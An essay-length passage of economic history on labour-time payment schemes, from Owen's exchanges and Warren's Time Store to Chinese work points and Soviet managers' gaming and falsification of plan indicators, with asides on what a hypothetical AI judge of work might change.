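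Other disputes were about how much different people's work should be worth. William Hawkes Smith, a Birmingham co-operator, asked how the exchange should value a picture whose paper cost half a crown but which sold for four guineas, more than thirty times as much. Co-operators in Leicester argued that a weaver's hour was intrinsically worth as much as a sculptor's, although the weaver earned three halfpence and the sculptor six times that. *The Crisis* announced that the sixpenny rate applied only to men, and that women and children would be paid "according to their utility". Chapman Gibbs writes that many women refused to sell their products until the exchange offered them equal rates, and that they succeeded. Dean, however, cites the historian Barbara Taylor, who found no record of whether the exchange ever corrected the women's prices. The exchange could not have settled whether to pay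 a seamstress as much as a tailor by learning more about how long she took to make a shirt.

The choice of valuers mattered too. Holyoake reports that the directors of one exchange let friends and acquaintances load the shelves with useless things at a special rate. William Robert Wood, whom Owen recommended to manage the Birmingham branch, insisted on valuers who knew what each article would fetch outside the exchange. This would have protected the stock. In the example, such a valuer would cut the hat from 14 hours to 8, and an AI judge could do so on the first day the hat failed to sell. But the hatter would then receive credit for what buyers would pay, regardless of his hours, as he already did in the market. Holyoake also suggests taking goods of uncertain demand at the depositor's own price and paying only once they sell. The hatter would then bear the risk of making hats that nobody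 wanted.

### Rent, theft and quarrels

The exchange might have failed even with excellent valuers. William Bromley, who held the lease on the Gray's Inn Road building, let Owen use it rent-free during 1832 under a vague agreement. When the business seemed to be thriving, Bromley asked for £1,400 a year on top of the ground rent. The two could not agree, and in January 1833 the exchange had to leave at a few days' notice. Holyoake, who dates the eviction a year too late, says Bromley sent in 64 men who smashed the secretary's doors. Podmore thinks Bromley's request was reasonable and Owen had been "marvellously negligent".

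The main exchange did not reopen until May, in Charlotte Street. An audit in July found that 9,000 hours' worth of goods were missing, which Owen blamed mostly on theft during the move. A federation of trade societies then took over management. Its first quarterly accounts showed a profit of about £300, but more than £200 of this came from lectures and festivals. By June 1834 Samuel Austin, Owen's agent, was reporting a loss of £500, quarrels within the committee and public anger at its bad management. The exchange closed that year. The International Institute of Social History's *Work Hours on a Voucher* records that Owen had to cover a £2,500 shortfall. The Birmingham branch closed at about the same time for lack of support. It repaid all its debts and share capital, and gave the remaining £8 or so to the local hospital.

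William Lovett, a former storekeeper of a London co-operative, gave other reasons why the exchanges and similar shops failed. Owen's Sunday lectures drove away religious members, and magistrates would not help when a society's own staff robbed it. Members' wives also disliked having to use a single shop, perhaps because its books showed their husbands exactly what they had spent.

### The Time Store

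Josiah Warren, an American who had lived in Owen's failed community at New Harmony, Indiana, had opened a simpler shop, the Time Store, in Cincinnati in 1827. He priced materials and labour separately. A customer buying shoes that took ten hours to make would pay money for the leather, at cost, and owe ten hours of labour for the work. The customer would also owe labour for the time Warren spent serving at the counter. Warren therefore did not need to convert the price of leather into hours at a common rate such as sixpence an hour.

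Warren obtained the estimates of working time from people in each trade and displayed them in the shop, where customers could see them before they traded. Someone who had nothing to deposit could write a note promising some of his own labour. If Warren lost money on an article, he added the loss to its price, and he kept an open record of the store's expenses so that customers could check whether they had paid too much. He also posted a list of the goods he wanted, which would have discouraged people from bringing anything else.

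Warren's method required far fewer judgements than Owen's about how long work should take, and one storekeeper made them in front of the person they affected. Disagreements over skill did not arise in the same way, because everyone exchanged an hour for an hour, even a physician. The store ran for three years, and Warren considered it very successful, though he is the main source. He opened another store at New Harmony in 1842, which lasted two or three years.

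In 1828 some reformers in Philadelphia copied the plan but added elected officers and committees. They averaged the estimates when people in the same trade disagreed, and they held that work was worth no less because a woman or a child had done it. They refused to convert money into labour because they thought it could not be done without "palpable and flagrant injustice". Warren later blamed the failure of both the Philadelphia and the London schemes on joint management, on the principle that two people cannot drive one horse. He was an individualist and so inclined to that view, but a shop with one keeper does avoid most of the problems that arose at Gray's Inn Road in London. A whole economy could not operate this way, since people rarely meet those who make what they use.

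### Marx on labour money

In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857 and 1858, Karl Marx imagined labour notes replacing money across a whole economy. A bank would buy every product with notes for the labour time in it. The notes are good only if holders can exchange them for any other product, so the bank must also sell everything. It must verify the hours in each article, which Marx thought harder than testing the purity of gold. It must also work out how long the article should have taken with average equipment, and supply producers with the means to work at that pace.

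Even this would not be enough, because the holder of a note might want shoes when the bank had only hats. To keep its promise, the bank would have to decide how many hours the whole society spent on shoes and how many on hats, so it would be running production as well as trade. Marx concluded that it would be either "a despotic ruler of production and trustee of distribution" or a bookkeeper for a society that owned its means of production in common.

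He added that if people were free to ignore the bank, its notes would be like meal tickets for one restaurant. Charles West, a clerk whom Owen's exchange paid in notes, had already faced this problem in December 1832, when he had to pay £5 in rent and asked for cash instead.

An AI judge could do much of the bank's checking. But if Marx was right, accurate records of hours would still leave open who decides what people should make. Letting customers' choices decide would not be enough, because the bank would then have to lower the price of unwanted hats, and an hour spent on hats would no longer buy an hour spent on shoes.

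In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, written in 1875, Marx was more favourable to labour certificates, provided that society already owned the means of production. He suggested that in the first stage of communism, workers would receive certificates for the labour they had supplied, after deductions for investment, schools, health care and people unable to work. They could then use the certificates to claim goods that had taken the same amount of labour to produce.

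Marx nevertheless thought this arrangement unequal in two ways. First, it rewards natural ability, because a stronger or more gifted person can do more labour in the same time or work for longer. Second, people with the same certificate have different needs. If two workers each receive 40 hours' worth of goods, and one lives alone while the other supports three children, the first has 40 hours' worth to live on and the second family has 10 per head. Marx regarded these defects as unavoidable at first and hoped that society would later be rich enough to provide for people according to their needs. Counting hours more accurately would not remove either defect.

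### Time banks and Twin Oaks

Modern time banks count everyone's hour the same, so skilled work earns no more than unskilled work. The American lawyer Edgar Cahn began promoting them in the 1980s. A member who spends an hour driving a neighbour to hospital earns one credit, and can spend it on an hour of gardening or bookkeeping from any other member. Since members exchange services, unsold goods don't pile up, although someone may still build up credits and find nothing to spend them on.

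Crediting every hour equally influences who takes part. An electrician who charges £40 an hour can earn one credit for an hour spent rewiring a neighbour's kitchen, and spend it on an hour of dog-walking that would have cost her £12. She may do so out of kindness, but she loses £28, so a time bank can easily run short of skilled tradespeople. Ithaca HOURS, a paper currency that began in New York State in 1991, dealt with this by setting one HOUR at ten dollars and letting professionals charge several HOURS for an hour's work, much as Owen had done for the cabinet-maker.

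Twin Oaks, a commune in rural Virginia, adopted the equal rate after first trying a variable one. A small group of admirers of *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, founded the commune in 1967 and took the idea of labour credits from the book. At first an hour earned more credits if few members wanted the job and fewer if many did, something like a market in chores. The commune later dropped this system, and an hour of any approved work now earns one credit. Cooking, cleaning and childcare count as much as making tofu for sale.

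Members keep their own records, and each owes a weekly quota of roughly 40 hours. In return, they all receive housing, food, health care and the same small allowance. Extra credits earn time off rather than a larger share of the goods, so members have fairly little reason to exaggerate their hours. People who live together can also often see who is working. The commune has lasted more than half a century and has never had more than about a hundred people. The historian Hilke Kuhlmann found that most of the other communities inspired by Skinner's novel soon collapsed.

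Twin Oaks also chooses its members after a trial visit, and anyone who dislikes the system can leave. A government could not choose its citizens this way, and few people with low scores could move elsewhere. The system's success with a hundred volunteers is therefore weak evidence of how a nation of strangers would respond, especially if their food depended on their scores, as it did for many Chinese villagers under the work-point system.

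The failures are not conclusive either, because Owen's exchange had to compete with ordinary shops. A state that paid everyone in labour notes would have no outside dealers buying up the shoes. But its officials also could not check shop prices to find that the hat was worth only 4 shillings.

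## Village accounts: work points on collective farms

Collective farms in the Soviet Union and China scored the labour of many millions of people, most of whom had few other ways to earn a living. They are the closest any large scheme has come to an economy in which an assessor rates individuals and the ratings determine what they receive. A clerk credited members with units of work through the year, and after the harvest the farm shared out what was left in proportion to those units, so members had no fixed wage.

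### Soviet labour-days

The Soviet unit was the *trudoden*, or labour-day, which farms adopted around 1930. A day's work could earn more or less than one labour-day, depending on the job's daily norm and category. From 1933 the government recommended seven categories, under which meeting the norm earned half a labour-day in the simplest jobs and two in the most skilled. Tractor drivers earned credit by the area they ploughed, and Soviet newspapers often complained that they ploughed too shallow.

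A farm first had to deliver its quota to the state, pay the station that supplied its tractors, and set aside seed and fodder. Members shared the rest, so they learned what a labour-day was worth only after they had worked it. In 1946, a drought year, most farms paid less than a kilogram of grain per labour-day and some paid none. Many families lived mainly off their private plots, and from 1939 the law required each member to earn a minimum number of labour-days a year or risk losing the plot. Farms had little to share because of the amount the state took and the prices it paid, so more accurate records would not have made labour-days worth earning. In 1966 the government told farms to introduce guaranteed wages in place of labour-days.

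### From points to grain and cash

In China, the usual unit from the early 1960s was the production team, about 20 to 30 neighbouring households that farmed together. *Work Points in the People's Republic of China, 1950s to the 1980s* (Ghosh, 2025) describes how the system reduced every activity to a daily number of points, usually 1 to 10 for men and 1 to 9 for women. At the end of the year, the team divided its income by its total points to find the value of one point.

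Most of that income was grain. The team gave each household a ration based on the number and ages of its members and distributed the rest by work points. It deducted the value of all the grain, including the ration, from what the household had earned, and paid any balance in cash.

Suppose a team has 100 people, of whom 40 work. Each worker earns 10 points a day for 300 days, so the team's total is 120,000 points. After it pays taxes, sells to the state and sets aside seed, the team has 2,000 yuan in cash and 20,000 kg of grain, which it values at 0.20 yuan a kilogram. Its income is 6,000 yuan, so a point is worth 5 fen (a fen is a hundredth of a yuan). If the team shares 70 per cent of the grain equally and the rest by points, three households of five people each would fare as follows.

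| Workers in household | Points | Value of points (yuan) | Grain received (kg) | Value of grain (yuan) | Cash balance (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,000 | 450 | 1,150 | 230 | 220 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 150 | 850 | 170 | −20 |

The household with one worker owes the team 20 yuan. Villagers called such families "overspending households". If the family cannot pay, the team is 20 yuan short when it pays the others.

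Suppose the next harvest is the same, but the leader gives in to pressure and credits everyone with 12 points for the same day's work. The total rises to 144,000 points and each is worth about 4.2 fen. A worker with 3,600 points still earns 150 yuan, so nobody has gained. But if the leader had kept one worker at 10 points, that worker would have earned only about 125 yuan. Everyone therefore has a reason to press for more points, and every successful claim lowers the neighbours' income. An AI judge that divided a fixed sum by score would create the same conflict.

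Points were also comparable only within a team. Huaiyin Li (2018), in *Institutions and Work Incentives in Collective Farming in Maoist China*, drew on interviews with 131 former team members from 16 provinces. Some recalled that a standard day of 10 points had been worth 1 yuan in Zhejiang, on the fertile east coast, but as little as 0.03 yuan in one team in Gansu, in the dry north-west. Larger co-operatives tried pooling income across teams in 1956 and 1957. A former accountant explained that if one team produced 100 units of grain and another 50, each received 75, so nobody was willing to work hard.

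### How much to pay by work

The economist Amartya Sen published a model in 1966 of how a co-operative farm should divide its income between work and need. Suppose that N identical members share a fraction *a* of the income in proportion to their labour and the rest equally. For an extra day's work, a member receives

(marginal product)/N + *a* × (1 − 1/N) × (average product).

The marginal product is what the extra day adds to the team's income, and the average product is the team's income per day worked. The first term is the member's equal share of the addition. The second is what the member gains by doing a larger share of the total labour, and most of it comes out of the other members' income.

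The team in the example has 40 workers and earns 6,000 yuan from 12,000 days of work, so its average product is 50 fen a day. Suppose another day of weeding would add only 20 fen. If the team shares everything equally (*a* = 0), the member who does the weeding gets half a fen and will probably stay at home. If it pays entirely by work (*a* = 1), he gets about 49 fen, so he has a reason to work even if he values a day's rest at more than the 20 fen his work would add. If *a* is 0.4, he gets 20 fen, exactly what his work adds. Sen showed that, in general, the best fraction to distribute by work is the marginal product divided by the average product. He also showed that if members cared about one another's welfare as much as their own, any division would produce the right amount of work.

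Perfect scoring, then, can make people work too much for too little result, especially where many people share little land. But the model assumes that the team can measure labour. Lin (1989), in *The Household Responsibility System in China's Rural Reform*, accepts the point about overwork but argues that people in real teams worked too little. Farm work stretches over months and many fields, and workers often switch tasks. Bad weeding may not show until the harvest, when nobody can tell its effects from the weather's. Close supervision took too many resources, so extra effort earned few extra points.

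### Three ways of awarding points

Under time rates, the clerk recorded attendance. Some teams in Henan split the day into three sessions, worth 2, 4 and 4 points for a man. Li's interviewees remembered many ways to earn the points without doing much work. When a row of people broke up lumps of earth with rakes after ploughing, they struck each lump several times while the leader was watching, and once or twice, at random, when he was not. Careless weeders swept their hoes over the weeds without removing them, which villagers called "flying over the grass". A few people slipped away on the road to the fields and rejoined the others on the way home.

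Under task rates, the clerk recorded the quantity of work each member did. One team gave a point for every 5 kg of grass a member cut for the animals in early spring, but required 8 kg in summer, when grass was plentiful. People worked much faster under this system, and an elderly villager in Hebei estimated that four workers on task rates could do the work of five on time rates. When spreading manure, villagers raked the edges of rows to claim them before others could. But they also did hasty work because points depended on quantity, not quality, as the multitask model would predict. Teams often used task rates for harvesting or transplanting rice, where the amount was easy to count, and time rates for other work.

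The third method came from Dazhai, a village in Shanxi that Mao Zedong held up as a national model in 1964. The clerk recorded only the days worked. Every month or every few months, members met and proposed their own daily ratings, which their neighbours then discussed. The meeting could consider strength, skill, diligence and political attitude. In principle, it could reward work that the other methods missed. An interviewee told Li about a woman who used to turn over sweet potato vines that the person beside her had skipped. She would have earned no extra points for this under time rates, and fewer points under task rates.

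This is the method most like an AI judge that weighs all the evidence about a person. Its main difficulty was that people had to criticise their neighbours to their faces. *Chen Village*, an account of one village in Guangdong by the sociologists Anita Chan, Richard Madsen and Jonathan Unger, describes how the meetings at first encouraged hard work, but members later narrowed the gaps between ratings to avoid quarrels, and the strongest workers became discouraged. Once ratings hardly varied, they mostly recorded attendance. A former party secretary in Shanxi told Li that the evaluations in his village had been "quite fair", though he had been one of the officials in charge.

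### Women's points and political attitude

In one Henan village, a woman who worked the same three sessions as a man received 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 points, or 8.5 to his 10. Observing her work more closely would not have raised her score, because the scale capped it in advance. Task rates could in principle remove the gap by awarding the same points for a bundle of rice seedlings whoever planted it. But cooking, sewing and looking after children at home earned no points under any of the methods. The historian Gail Hershatter interviewed women in Shaanxi for *The Gender of Memory* (2011), and many remembered sewing and spinning late into the night after a day in the fields.

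Even so, a low score could be better than none. Unger points out in *Abandoning Collective Farming and the Effects on Labour* that women on the teams earned their own points and visibly brought income into the family. This especially helped unmarried daughters. When families took over the land in the early 1980s, women worked under the male head of the household, and nobody recorded what they contributed.

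Rating people's political attitude had less to do with the harvest. It gave members a reason to display enthusiasm and put people from former landlord families at a disadvantage they could hardly argue away. Political history also affected who dared to complain. Li reports that villagers with a "historical problem", such as having served as a local constable before the revolution, seldom challenged abusive leaders, while those with clean records were bolder. An AI judge could ignore family background if instructed to, but if instructed to penalise the grandchildren of landlords, it would probably do so more consistently than any village meeting.

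### Effort and output

Louis Putterman, an American economist, studied the accounts of teams in Dahe, a commune in Hebei. According to Li, Putterman's 1993 book found that income there was proportional to work points and that members responded to the prospect of higher pay. But Burkett and Putterman (1993), in *The supply of labour by individuals to a Chinese collective farm*, used records for 1979 on individual members of five Dahe teams and found no significant response to differences in expected earnings. They suggest that egalitarian leaders may have varied pay too little for it to matter. Much of the labour was voluntary, though their results imply that a significant part was not. They also found some support for models such as Sen's, in which people work too much, rather than shirk, because an extra day's work earns them the average product.

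The case against work points rests more on what happened after teams gave them up. Between 1979 and 1983, nearly all teams divided their land among households, which could keep or sell whatever they grew beyond a fixed quota. A family that weeded badly now had less grain for itself, so nobody needed to score its weeding.

Lin compared 29 provinces that moved away from collective farming at different speeds between 1980 and 1983. After allowing for land, labour, tractors, fertiliser and lasting differences between provinces, he estimated that the change raised a farm's productivity by about 15 per cent. Since 83.5 per cent of teams switched in those years, the national gain was about 13 per cent, or half of the 26 per cent growth in farm output. Labour-days per acre of wheat fell from about 155 to 100, but this probably overstates the increase in effort, because collective farming gave people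 a reason to have more days recorded. In *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992), Lin extended the analysis and again attributed about half of the growth from 1978 to 1984 to the end of collective farming.

McMillan, Whalley and Zhu (1987), in *Incentive Effects of Price Rises and Payment-System Changes on Chinese Agricultural Productivity*, asked how strong peasants' incentives must have been to explain the 37 per cent rise in productivity between 1978 and 1984, given that the state had also raised the prices it paid. They concluded that peasants in the teams had behaved as if they received a third of what their extra work produced. They estimated that better incentives accounted for three quarters of the rise and higher prices for the rest. They acknowledge that their method would attribute any gains from better seeds, or from growing crops on more suitable land, to the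 new system.

Critics think both estimates give household farming too much credit. The state raised the price it paid for above-quota crops by about 40 per cent in 1979, and national fertiliser use more than doubled between 1975 and 1980. A former team official in Zhejiang told Li that hybrid rice alone had raised his team's rice harvest by half. National output also stagnated from 1985 to 1988, when every household already had its own land. This stagnation doesn't rule out a large effect from household farming, since a change in incentives could raise effort once and then have no further effect on growth.

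Sun and Chen, in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*, review a more serious objection by Xu. Lin had compared each year's harvest with the share of teams that had switched by the end of that year, so some of the harvest came before the switch. When Xu used the previous year's share instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Sun and Chen made the same correction, added data on irrigation and weather, and used earlier droughts and floods to predict which provinces would switch. They found that a complete switch raised crop output by roughly 30 per cent, more than Lin had found. But their method did not work when they controlled for changes that affected the whole country in a particular year, so they left out those controls. If a new seed spread everywhere in 1982, their estimate for household farming might include some of the seed's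 effect.

Household farming probably raised output substantially, but its exact share of the increase is uncertain. We also can't tell from the evidence how much a better scorer could have achieved, because the reform both abolished the scoring and changed who owned the crop. Sun and Chen cite an estimate by Dong and Dow that supervision took 10 to 20 per cent of a team's labour time. In the example with 40 workers, that would equal four to eight people supervising full-time. Cheap automatic monitoring could have freed most of them for farm work.

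The politics of the reform are also weaker evidence against work points than they first appear. Lin describes household farming as a spontaneous movement of peasants. But when Unger interviewed people from 28 villages in 1983, 24 of them said that officials far above the village had made the decision alone. Meng (2025), in *Demystifying the complexity of institutional change*, argues that peasants, local officials and the central authorities brought about the change through their interaction. Judging by the accounts Unger heard, about three quarters of households welcomed the change. Old people without close relatives and families with many dependants were more worried, because the team had given weaker members lighter work that still earned points.

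### A judge who lives in the village

Li argues that, outside the most radically egalitarian years and the poorest areas, points and social pressure together gave most people enough reason to work. A team leader had to supervise more than a hundred people in scattered fields, so workmates did most of the watching. They shared the team's income and could gossip about a slacker, complain to the leader or refuse to have the person in their group next time. Kibbutz members put similar pressure on one another. Many of Li's interviewees insisted that only a few people in each team shirked persistently. Li acknowledges that his evidence is limited because the interviewers questioned their own relatives, neighbours and acquaintances more than thirty years after the events, and people may not readily describe themselves as lazy.

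The same pressure held back the best workers. Under time rates, someone who moved ahead of the others in the row earned no more and made them look slow. They would ask why she was being so silly. Most villagers settled for work that was just passable.

The leader had to be careful too, because he could not dismiss anyone, gained little personally from a better harvest, and was scoring his relatives and neighbours. He might give 8 points instead of 10 for bad work, or order the group to do it again, but he could not be harsh very often. He could also do favours. One villager described a leader who said his father was old and in poor health, and let him watch the melon garden, where he could sit in the shade and eat watermelon. A former accountant in Anhui remembered a much worse case, in which the leader gave his own family the easy jobs and the people he disliked the dirty ones. Most people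 who discussed favouritism with Li thought it was occasional and fairly minor.

They had some protection against it. The clerk read each member's points aloud to the group and entered them in a booklet the member kept. The accountant posted the totals every month. Villagers knew from years of experience what each job should earn, and in some teams they could force a leader out.

An AI judge would have no relatives to favour and no need to stay on good terms with anyone, so it could give neighbours very different scores without fear of a quarrel. But it would still need evidence of who had skipped the vines, which cameras might provide. If it relied on workmates' reports instead, some workmates would keep quiet and others would exaggerate, because they would know that a bad report could reduce a neighbour's food and increase their own. The judge could easily publish its scores, as the accountant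 did, but villagers who thought the scores were wrong would have to complain to whoever ran the system, who would probably not live in the village.

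## Interviews and archives: what Soviet managers did to meet success indicators

Soviet ministries in Moscow supervised thousands of enterprises, usually from far away, so they judged and paid managers by *success indicators*, which were plan measures such as tonnage or gross output. Former managers told Western interviewers how they met these targets, and party and court files show the extreme measures some of them took.

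The Politburo, the party's highest committee, set the country's priorities. Planners turned these into production targets for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. A factory's annual plan also covered costs, labour productivity and wages, but output generally mattered most. A director whose factory missed its monthly output target by one percentage point lost a bonus of 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 per cent, as the economic historian Mark Harrison notes in *Forging Success* (2010).

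Suppose a director earns 1,000 roubles a month and can get a 40 per cent bonus for meeting the factory's target. He gets 1,000 roubles whether the factory reaches 90 or 99 per cent of the target, and 1,400 if it reaches 100 per cent. Directors' senior staff shared in the gains, so they had a similar interest in reaching the target.

### Weight, number, area and value

In *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*, the British economist Alec Nove (1958) examined what happened when managers worked to these measures. Each measure left out something customers cared about, so the multitask problem arose in factories too.

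A plan set in tonnes favoured heavy goods. Nove wrote in a later book that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously thick for this reason, and that paper and sheet glass had the same problem. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained publicly that factories made chandeliers too heavy. The economist Michael Ellman described a chemical equipment factory in Tambov that avoided switching to better models because they weighed less.

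Plans that counted units favoured small goods. In one common story, a shoe factory made 100,000 pairs for young boys instead of men's shoes because its leather ration made more pairs that way. Collective farms ploughed shallowly because their plans measured the area ploughed. Farms could meet a target for yield per hectare by under-reporting their land. Harrison found that a cotton farm in Uzbekistan had concealed some of its land in 1958, so that its harvest seemed to come from fewer hectares.

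Many factories had a target in roubles for the gross value of their output, which included the value of the materials they had bought. Suppose a workshop can sew 100 jackets a month and adds 20 roubles of work to each. Its gross output is 5,000 roubles if the cloth costs 30 roubles a jacket, and 10,000 roubles if the cloth costs 80. The workshop can double its gross output by using the more expensive cloth, even though it still adds only 2,000 roubles of work. Khrushchev gave the example of the furniture industry, which made sofas too large because that was the easiest way to fulfil a plan in roubles.

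Targets for cutting costs or raising productivity compared a factory's output with its inputs, so a manager could meet them by using worse materials or hiding some inputs. In 1953, a building-materials factory near Moscow hired more workers than its plan allowed and left the extra workers out of its productivity figures.

### The nail factory

The most famous example of a bad indicator comes from a story about a nail factory. In an April 1956 article, Nove wrote that the factory made only small nails when its plan set a number, and only large ones when planners changed the target to a weight. He named no factory. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962) reprint the passage in *The Data*, a study of Soviet industrial statistics, and call it "classic, if apocryphal". In 1957 *Newsweek* placed the story in the city of Kuibyshev, but this is weak evidence that it is true, because the anecdote was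 already circulating.

The version with a single gigantic nail is a cartoon, which the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* apparently published in 1954. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and the manager answers that it doesn't matter, because they have fulfilled the nail plan in one go. The nail factory is therefore better treated as a joke about Soviet planning than as a case, and the chandeliers and the Tambov machinery are stronger evidence.

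Nove also explains why planners couldn't easily fix the problem. Setting a separate target for every type of nail would have meant controlling each factory from Moscow in absurd detail. By 1957 planners were already collecting regular reports on more than 10,000 commodities.

### What former managers told interviewers

The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers and officials who had left the country, and published the results in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). They mostly described events in the 1930s. They had spent much of their time protecting themselves against late supplies and sudden changes of plan.

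One way managers protected themselves was to request more supplies than they needed. A manager who needed 100 tonnes of steel might request 125, expecting the ministry to cut every request by a fifth. But once the ministry assumed that everyone did this, an honest manager who requested 100 tonnes would receive 80.

Managers also understated what their factories could produce and kept spare machines and materials that the ministry did not know about. A factory that could make 120 engines a month but had a plan for 100 could lose several days' work to a late delivery and still earn its bonus. Reporting all 120 would have brought a higher target the next year (the ratchet effect).

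When a factory made several products, managers met the total target with whichever were easiest to make and let customers wait for the rest. To obtain scarce materials, many employed a *tolkach*, or "pusher", who visited suppliers and ministries and used favours, barter or bribes to speed up deliveries. Since supplies often came late and the bonus depended on the month's total, factories did much of their work in a rush at the end of the month, which Russians called "storming". If they still fell short, they "prolonged the day" by including goods finished in the first days of the next month.

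Some of this was useful. A pusher might get steel to a factory that would otherwise have stood idle, and a hidden stock of parts could keep a production line running. Ministry officials often couldn't tell whether a manager had broken a rule to help the plan or to help himself.

Berliner's interviewees were not a random sample. Many had ended the Second World War outside the Soviet Union and did not want to return, so they had reasons to describe its economy as dishonest and chaotic. Managers who had done well under the system were probably less likely to leave. But few people like to admit to their own frauds. When the economist Susan Linz interviewed later emigrants, nearly everyone said they knew about falsified reports except the accountants, who could have been held liable for them. Harrison adds that the authorities let only junior staff emigrate, many of whom knew about important events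 only second-hand.

Interviewees in several studies agreed that small falsifications were common and large ones rare. One of Berliner's interviewees said that inventing a figure was "a great crime" and that managers seldom risked it.

### Fraud in the archives

Harrison tested this claim against Soviet records that researchers could not see during the Cold War. In July 1946 the government issued a secret decree ordering a struggle against *pripiski*, fictional output that managers added to their reports. Courts held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. They convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted by January. Prison was the usual sentence, but four received the death penalty.

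The other records came from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members. Its files contain 101 investigations of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962, and investigators considered 88 of the complaints proven. Harrison sorted these 88 by method. The numbers below add up to more than 88 because some cases involved more than one method.

| Method | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
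| Using hidden reserves | 5 | A textile factory met its plan with equipment it was not supposed to have |
| Borrowing output from the next period | 21 | A tank factory reported tanks two weeks before it finished them |
| Simple fraud | 15 | A transport depot invented journeys for its drivers |
| Joint schemes between seller and buyer | 23 | Farms sold the state potatoes that they never delivered |
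| Unclear | 31 | |

Tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. This left only half a month for September's tanks, and on the last day of September it still had 44 per cent of them to complete. On 2 October it reported fulfilling 100.3 per cent of the September plan, although it did not finish until 15 October. The deception probably came out because the factory won third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew it had not earned the prize began to grumble.

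The potato scheme took place in Ovruch, a rural district of Ukraine. In November 1960 the Ukrainian government was short of potatoes and allowed farms to meet their quotas with certificates for potatoes they would ship in the spring. The farms in Ovruch "sold" 2,000 tonnes to the local procurement office for 680,000 roubles. In spring they had no potatoes to ship, so they "bought" them back at the retail price, for 1.4 million roubles. The records could then show that the farms had met their quota and that the office had bought and sold 2,000 tonnes at the planned profit. The farms had lost 720,000 roubles, and the towns of eastern Ukraine had not received the potatoes.

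Where the files give a figure, the frauds were large, averaging 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations. The average loss in the party cases was almost 1.7 million roubles, when the average monthly wage was between about 570 and 1,000 roubles. But somebody had selected these cases, probably because they were serious, so they don't show how common large frauds were. Moscow's files contain fewer than five cases a year, in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. That small number doesn't show that most managers were honest, and Harrison argues that most offences never reached the files.

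Harrison's data contain three waves of fraud, in wartime, around 1952 and around 1960. Harrison thinks that fraud itself increased, because the average loss was larger in years with more cases. A crackdown would presumably have lowered the average by bringing in many trivial cases. Harrison also suggests that managers copied one another.

Bonuses for reported results may encourage fraud in capitalist firms too. Harrison cites a 2009 survey by the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, in which 6.6 per cent of firms with no performance pay for senior executives had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 per cent of firms where more than half of executive pay depended on performance. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

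### Superiors who needed the plan to succeed

The regional party secretary in Chelyabinsk knew that the tank factory had not met its September plan. Instead of reporting it, he told the director to finish the tanks by 5 October. A region's leaders also won promotion or avoided criticism by showing that the factories and farms below them had met their plans, so exposing a fraud could damage their careers.

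In the last days of 1960, leaders in Chelyabinsk city accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished, although the buildings lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and some had no roof. The city administration had already shared out a bonus of a million roubles for the previous year's construction. Residents were furious and newspapers criticised the scandal, but the provincial party defended those responsible.

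About a fifth of the people implicated in the party investigations were local party leaders, government officials or ministry staff above the manager, but such people made up only about 6 per cent of the defendants in the trials. Four out of five party cases ended with a transfer to another post or something milder, and the commission considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no relation between the size of a fraud and the penalty. People who reported their bosses could expect retaliation.

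Even the top leadership could be complicit. In late 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match the United States in meat consumption per head by 1965, which would have required meat deliveries to rise from 8 million to more than 20 million tonnes. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Ryazan province, made ambitious promises that Khrushchev publicly endorsed. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, and officials counted future deliveries as already made and counted the same meat more than once as it circulated between provinces. By October 1960 the province's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and owed 350 million. Larionov shot himself, and the affair still counted against Khrushchev when his colleagues removed him in 1964.

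Harrison argues that the lies may have done less harm than actually meeting the target, because Larionov would have had to slaughter even more animals, leaving less meat for later years. Accurate reports would have helped only if Khrushchev had been willing to lower the target.

A larger fraud took place in Uzbekistan, which grew most of the Soviet Union's cotton. By around 1980 the republic was reporting roughly 6 million tonnes of raw cotton a year. Soviet investigators later concluded that 4 to 5 million tonnes of the cotton reported over several years did not exist, and that the state had paid more than a billion roubles for it. Farms reported the cotton, processing plants certified that they had received it, and officials took bribes to accept the figures. Thousands of officials lost their posts. In 1988 a court sentenced Yuri Churbanov, the son-in-law of the former Soviet leader Leonid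 Brezhnev, to 12 years in prison for taking bribes. The exact scale of the fraud is uncertain, partly because the chief investigators faced accusations of forcing confessions.

Better measurement would have helped with some of these problems much more than others. If a lorry depot's plan is set in tonne-kilometres (the weight of its loads times the distance it carries them), its drivers may carry heavy loads on pointless journeys and report them truthfully, as Nove says Soviet drivers did. The fault is in the indicator, which doesn't measure whether a journey is useful. An AI judge that looked at what customers had asked for could identify the useless journeys.

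A better indicator would not stop the depot from inventing journeys, but an AI judge could check the reported journeys against fuel records and the customers' own stocks. Soviet statisticians had little time for such checks. According to Nutter and colleagues, each office had 10 to 15 days to process its data, and in 1953 only 3 to 4 per cent of the people doing statistical work had electric calculating machines.

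If the depot's supervisor gains from the invented journeys because they also count towards the ministry's plan, an AI judge would be sending evidence of fraud to someone who would prefer not to have it. The party secretary in Chelyabinsk already knew when the tanks were ready. The judge would have to report to somebody who did not benefit from the false figures and had the power to act on them.

### How price rises became economic growth

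Some distortions reached the national accounts. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) explains that the state strictly controlled the prices of existing goods, but a factory had considerable influence over the price of a new one. Managers could therefore alter a product slightly, call it new, charge more and stop making the old version.

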